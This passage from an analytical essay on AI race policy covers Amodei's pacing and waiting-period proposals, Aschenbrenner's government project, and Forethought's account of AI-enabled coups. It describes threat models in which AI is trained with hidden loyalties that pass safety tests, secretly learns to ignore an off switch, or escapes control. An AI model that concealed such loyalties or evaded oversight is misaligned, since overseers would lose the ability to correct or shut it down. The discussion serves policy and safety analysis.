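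1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination are legally difficult.
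3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the US lead. If the American companies slowed down together, none would lose ground to the others. To slow China as well, he asked Washington to withhold advanced chips and chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access to foreign data centres, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). He would reduce both *f* and *g* in the formula above.

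A delay of a year or two is probably longer than the current lead. If the United States delayed by a year and China did not slow down, a six-month lead would become a six-month deficit. Export controls might not prevent this in time, since Chinese companies would keep the chips they already had. To delay that long without falling behind, the United States would need a much larger lead or an agreement with China.

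### Reactions in Beijing and Washington

China responded within two days, shortly before a planned meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and said its real aim was to curb Chinese AI, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

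In a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser thought it unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after Amodei had labelled it a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative portrayals of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats. Anthropic argues instead that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead. Beijing's public anger is weak evidence of what it would accept in private, but it suggests that the measures meant to protect the lead will make global coordination harder.

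Some Western critics thought Amodei was too soft on China. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump, who had posted repeatedly that week about winning in AI. Leavy's charge would be fair if American companies slowed down while chip sales to China continued. Companies can slow down by themselves, but only governments can tighten export controls, and the H200 decision shows that governments may not do so.

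Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the essay. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the industry police itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position could gain from an agreement that kept its competitors behind.

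### From pacing to waiting periods

On 30 November 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel with more specific proposals. He argued that the size of the risks depends heavily on how companies build AI and how societies govern it. He still considered a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

His main proposal for slowing recursive self-improvement is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend. During that time, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

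Lifland estimates that the longer waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are median forecasts with wide uncertainty, and Lifland generously assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. If the 14-day version stayed in place throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

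A six-month lead could absorb these delays even if China did not slow down, though the longest would use up most of it. The waiting period is therefore much more compatible with keeping the lead than the extra year or two that Amodei discussed in September, but it would also allow much less time for safety research.

According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers worries about China by arguing that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Mowshowitz agrees. Amodei also backs the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on export controls. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

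Lifland wants the United States to go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the US is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and the CCP seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume work as slowly as they could without losing to China. He and Amodei disagree about whether to pause first, but neither would let China take the lead if it refused to cooperate.

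## The danger of a power seizure inside the leading democracy

A democracy that stayed ahead of China would still have to control the people who command its strongest AI. If a president or a chief executive used that AI to escape elections and courts, the country would become a dictatorship despite its lead over China. The fifth step of the argument assumes that this will not happen. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have different ideas about how to prevent it.

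### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would take charge of building superintelligence. He called this "The Project" and expected it to look more like defence contracting than outright nationalisation. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for a vast expansion of chips and power. He offered this mainly as a forecast, but he also thought it was the only sane option.

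One of his reasons is that he does not trust the companies. He thinks the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might well be able to overthrow the US government, and would not need the employees' cooperation, because AI would already be doing most of their work. He also thinks private companies cannot keep out Chinese spies. And he does not want a startup to decide whether to delay the next training run if safety tests gave ambiguous results while China was catching up.

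Aschenbrenner relies on existing institutions to restrain the government itself. He argues that checks such as the Constitution, the courts and generals' refusal to follow illegal orders have lasted for hundreds of years, whereas the AI companies' special governance structures collapsed the first time they were tested. He wants Congress involved, and notes that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm The Project's key officials, and he expects allied democracies that join the effort to provide a further check.

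Aschenbrenner also points out that the US armed forces could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. But nuclear weapons cannot patrol a city or arrest a judge, so anyone who wanted to rule with them would still need thousands of people to cooperate. AI could do much of those people's work, and a general's refusal would matter little if somebody else controlled the drones. Aschenbrenner recognizes that AI might let a chief executive do without employees, but it might also let a president do without soldiers.

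To keep the Project secret, its researchers would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. These measures would make it harder for China to steal the system, but also harder for anyone inside to warn the public about a plot to seize power. Aschenbrenner wanted the government in charge no matter which administration was in office, so his plan depends on the checks working even under a president who wants to evade them. He admitted that hardly anyone had worked out how they would operate.

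### Amodei's limits on governments and companies

Amodei does not want to entrust powerful AI fully to either governments or companies. He worries that because AI tools need so few operators, a small group in a democracy could use them to get around the laws and customs that stop armies and intelligence agencies from acting against their own citizens. He says some of these safeguards are already weakening in some democracies.

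In January 2026, Amodei proposed that democracies use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He treats domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda as entirely illegitimate. But he thinks the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could previously have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, and perhaps a constitutional amendment.

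Amodei's rule gives less guidance on autonomous weapons. Autocracies will build them, so a democracy that also builds them becomes more like its adversaries in that respect, but he thinks democracies may need them for defence. His main fear is that with too few "fingers on the button", a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

By June, Amodei had more specific proposals:

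- Autonomous weapons, and the systems that direct them, should respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A court or legal review panel could hold an off switch, the AI could learn in training to respond to legitimate oversight, or both.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home, and the ban should ideally cover the police as well as the armed forces.
- Congress should close the loophole that lets the government buy people's data from private companies and analyse it in bulk.
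- Anyone facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory penalty, should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses in that case.

An off switch for military drones matters more than a ban on using them at home. A country could build a drone army to fight abroad and then order it home, and a president attempting a coup would already be willing to break the law. Someone outside the president's control must therefore be able to shut the drones down. Even an off switch might fail if the president could replace the people who held it, or if the AI had secretly learned to ignore it.

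Amodei wants companies to face regulation and to have more separation of powers than is normal in business. He suggests that they publicly commit not to stockpile military hardware, use their products for propaganda, or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. One example he gives of a check is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. Aschenbrenner's doubts about company governance apply to this kind of check, since it has to work even when the executives it is supposed to restrain oppose it.

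In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon came into conflict over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, both of which Amodei wants to restrict. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help people seize power, had already said in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) that no explicit checks stopped the president from demanding AI without guardrails for use throughout the government and the armed forces. He thought companies might have little bargaining power to refuse, because the government could go to a competitor.

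A company's refusal is an awkward check on government because voters did not choose the company's executives. Aschenbrenner argues that elected governments should control the military, and a defence official could make the same argument against a supplier that vetoes military uses of its product. The objection is weaker here, since a company that declines to supply a surveillance system is not commanding an army. But it is a good reason to put the limits in legislation, which would bind every supplier and every administration, rather than in contracts.

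### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A leader could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI that obeys that leader. Someone could train AI to have a hidden loyalty. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI much stronger than anyone else's, and use it to plan a takeover, hack opponents or design weapons.

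The danger of openly loyal AI comes mainly from heads of state, because they already command the people AI would replace. Competition with China gives a president a respectable reason to automate the armed forces quickly, perhaps before Congress has settled whom the machines should obey. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that automating the military would settle that question by default, even if nobody had thought about it. For example, if California tried to secede, the AI would have to support one side or neither.

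Training AI to follow the law would help, but the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis. Davidson suggests the AI could predict how Supreme Court judges would rule if acting in good faith. He also wants military systems to answer to many people instead of one. Slowing AI development would give legislators time to write such rules, but only if the armed forces did not use that time to automate with the AI they already had.

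The danger of hidden loyalties comes more from inside the companies. The people who shape a model's behaviour late in its training could add an unreported stage that made it loyal to them. If they could also read the company's safety tests, they could train the model to pass them. The model might then pass its loyalty on to its successors and to the military systems it helped design.

That last step could be very hard. Davidson expects an automated military to contain hundreds of different AI systems, and contractors or other AIs might notice flaws in the designs. Rivalry with China could help, because a military worried about Chinese spies inside AI companies has a reason to look for hidden loyalties. But a company in a hurry has less time for such checks, and merging the companies would remove one of the best. Two companies that trained their models separately could inspect each other's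 for hidden loyalties. They could also divide control of a robot, so that one company's AI operates it and the other's can shut it down.

Davidson says very few people are working on how to detect loyalties deliberately hidden in AI models. Extra time would be especially valuable for this research. He also suggests that companies deposit copies of their models with a secure outside body, which could test them years later with better methods. A plotter could then no longer destroy the evidence by deleting the model.

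Exclusive access is harder to fix by slowing down. If every company slowed and the weaker ones caught up, the gap between the strongest AI and everyone else's would shrink. But if a company delayed releasing its best model and kept using it internally, its leaders would have sole access for longer. A waiting period that only barred the company from using the model for AI research would still let an executive use it to plan a coup.

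A company might keep its best model internal because it thought the model too dangerous to release. The model could still misbehave inside the company, and only a few executives and any officials they chose to share it with would have access to the strongest AI. Those officials could then use AI that was unavailable to the people they investigated or prosecuted. Amodei's June proposals are meant to prevent this.

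Amodei's proposed testing law could have a similar effect. It would let the government block the release of a dangerous model, which might leave the developer, and perhaps the government, as its only users. He would limit this power to four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism. These restrictions would make it harder for a president to use safety as a pretext for reserving a model for allies, but the developer would still have a model that nobody else could use.

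Outsiders therefore need to know who is using the strongest models inside a company, and for what. Davidson recommends monitoring how people in companies and government use large amounts of computing power, even when they have permission to use it. Evaluators embedded in the companies could do some of this if their job included examining the conduct of executives as well as the behaviour of the AI. In Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, he also recommends transparency requirements, shared control of military AI, and measures to protect AI systems from tampering.

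### How likely a coup is, and what it would mean abroad

When AXRP's host asked how likely an AI-enabled coup in the United States was, Davidson guessed 10% but called the number "very made up". He reasoned that a coup would take perhaps two uncertain steps: a leader would have to decide to do something egregious, and the plan would have to work. If each step has a 40% chance, the combined chance is 16%. He added that the figure might need to be higher because a coup could come through either a president or a company. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that he considers the danger comparable to that of AI itself taking over, which he also puts at about 10%.

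Like Amodei, Davidson thinks the risk is much greater in countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, whose rulers have most of the power they would need. But he doubts that withholding AI from autocracies would do more than delay the problem, because China will eventually develop its own powerful AI and could sell it to other governments.

A coup in the United States would also make an American lead in AI more dangerous to other countries. Davidson argues that American companies now compete to sell AI abroad, which keeps prices down, and that many powerful Americans would object to dominating countries such as Britain. A dictator could force the companies to charge extortionate prices, and foreign customers would have no other source of comparable AI. The countries in Amodei's coalition would then depend for AI on a regime much like the one they had united to resist.

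### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect themselves. These assumptions motivate a race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply a race would be extremely dangerous, even for the country that won it.

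A rival that expected to lose would have good reason to attack American data centres before the system was finished. The United States could avoid an attack if China had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, but then there would be no need to race. It could try to keep the project secret, but one that large would be hard to hide. Or China might hold back because it still thought it could win, but then the United States would have almost no lead to use for safety work. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

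If AI can give one country a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Other countries could keep up if AI improved gradually, so a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, which would leave researchers little time to develop new ways of controlling each generation. Losing control would be especially dangerous because the system would be strong enough to defeat every army in the world.

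Even if the United States avoided war and kept control of the AI system, its democracy might not survive. A system powerful enough to dominate China could also be used to dominate Americans. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. A coup would be far more likely to succeed, so democracy would depend on the goodwill of the few people in control.

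Katzke and Futerman think the system would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that overrode its operators' commands, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Working out those principles is partly a problem for political philosophy and law, and a race would leave too little time and openness to solve it. They also doubt that any limits could contain so much power. If none could, the best hope would be an enlightened despot, which is the opposite of what Aschenbrenner expects from the Constitution's framers.

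The best reply is that a country can have a weapon without letting any one person command it. Davidson thinks a central government project could reduce the risk of a coup if it were carefully designed to do so, because today's companies face so few constraints. He would prefer several regulated projects, which could check one another. A slower project could also end in a coup if one person controlled it. If China won, superintelligence would belong to a government that lacks independent courts and competitive elections, so an American project with imperfect checks could still be the lesser danger.

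This reply succeeds against the strongest version of Katzke and Futerman's claim, that an American victory would probably end liberal democracy whatever form the project took. It is less persuasive as a defence of racing. Someone has to design the checks, pass them into law and test them before the system exists. Aschenbrenner urges the government to hurry, but his plan leaves most of that work undone. A country that wants to remain democratic would have to use part of its lead to put these political safeguards in place, as well as to work on technical safety.

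The domestic danger also affects whether racing is rational. Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will too. In their illustration, both countries score 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. The lone racer's score is low because Katzke and Futerman expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or despotism. Aschenbrenner would dispute that score. If victory made the United States safe and left it free, racing alone might be worth more than mutual restraint, and each side would be tempted to race even if it expected the other to hold back.

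They accept that a government might still race if it did not trust its rival. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But this leaves out the chance that someone at home seizes a system that remains under control. If that chance were 10%, the total risk from building would be 19%, just below the 20% risk from holding back. If it were above about 11%, holding back would be safer. Safeguards that cut it to 2% would lower the total risk from building to about 12%.
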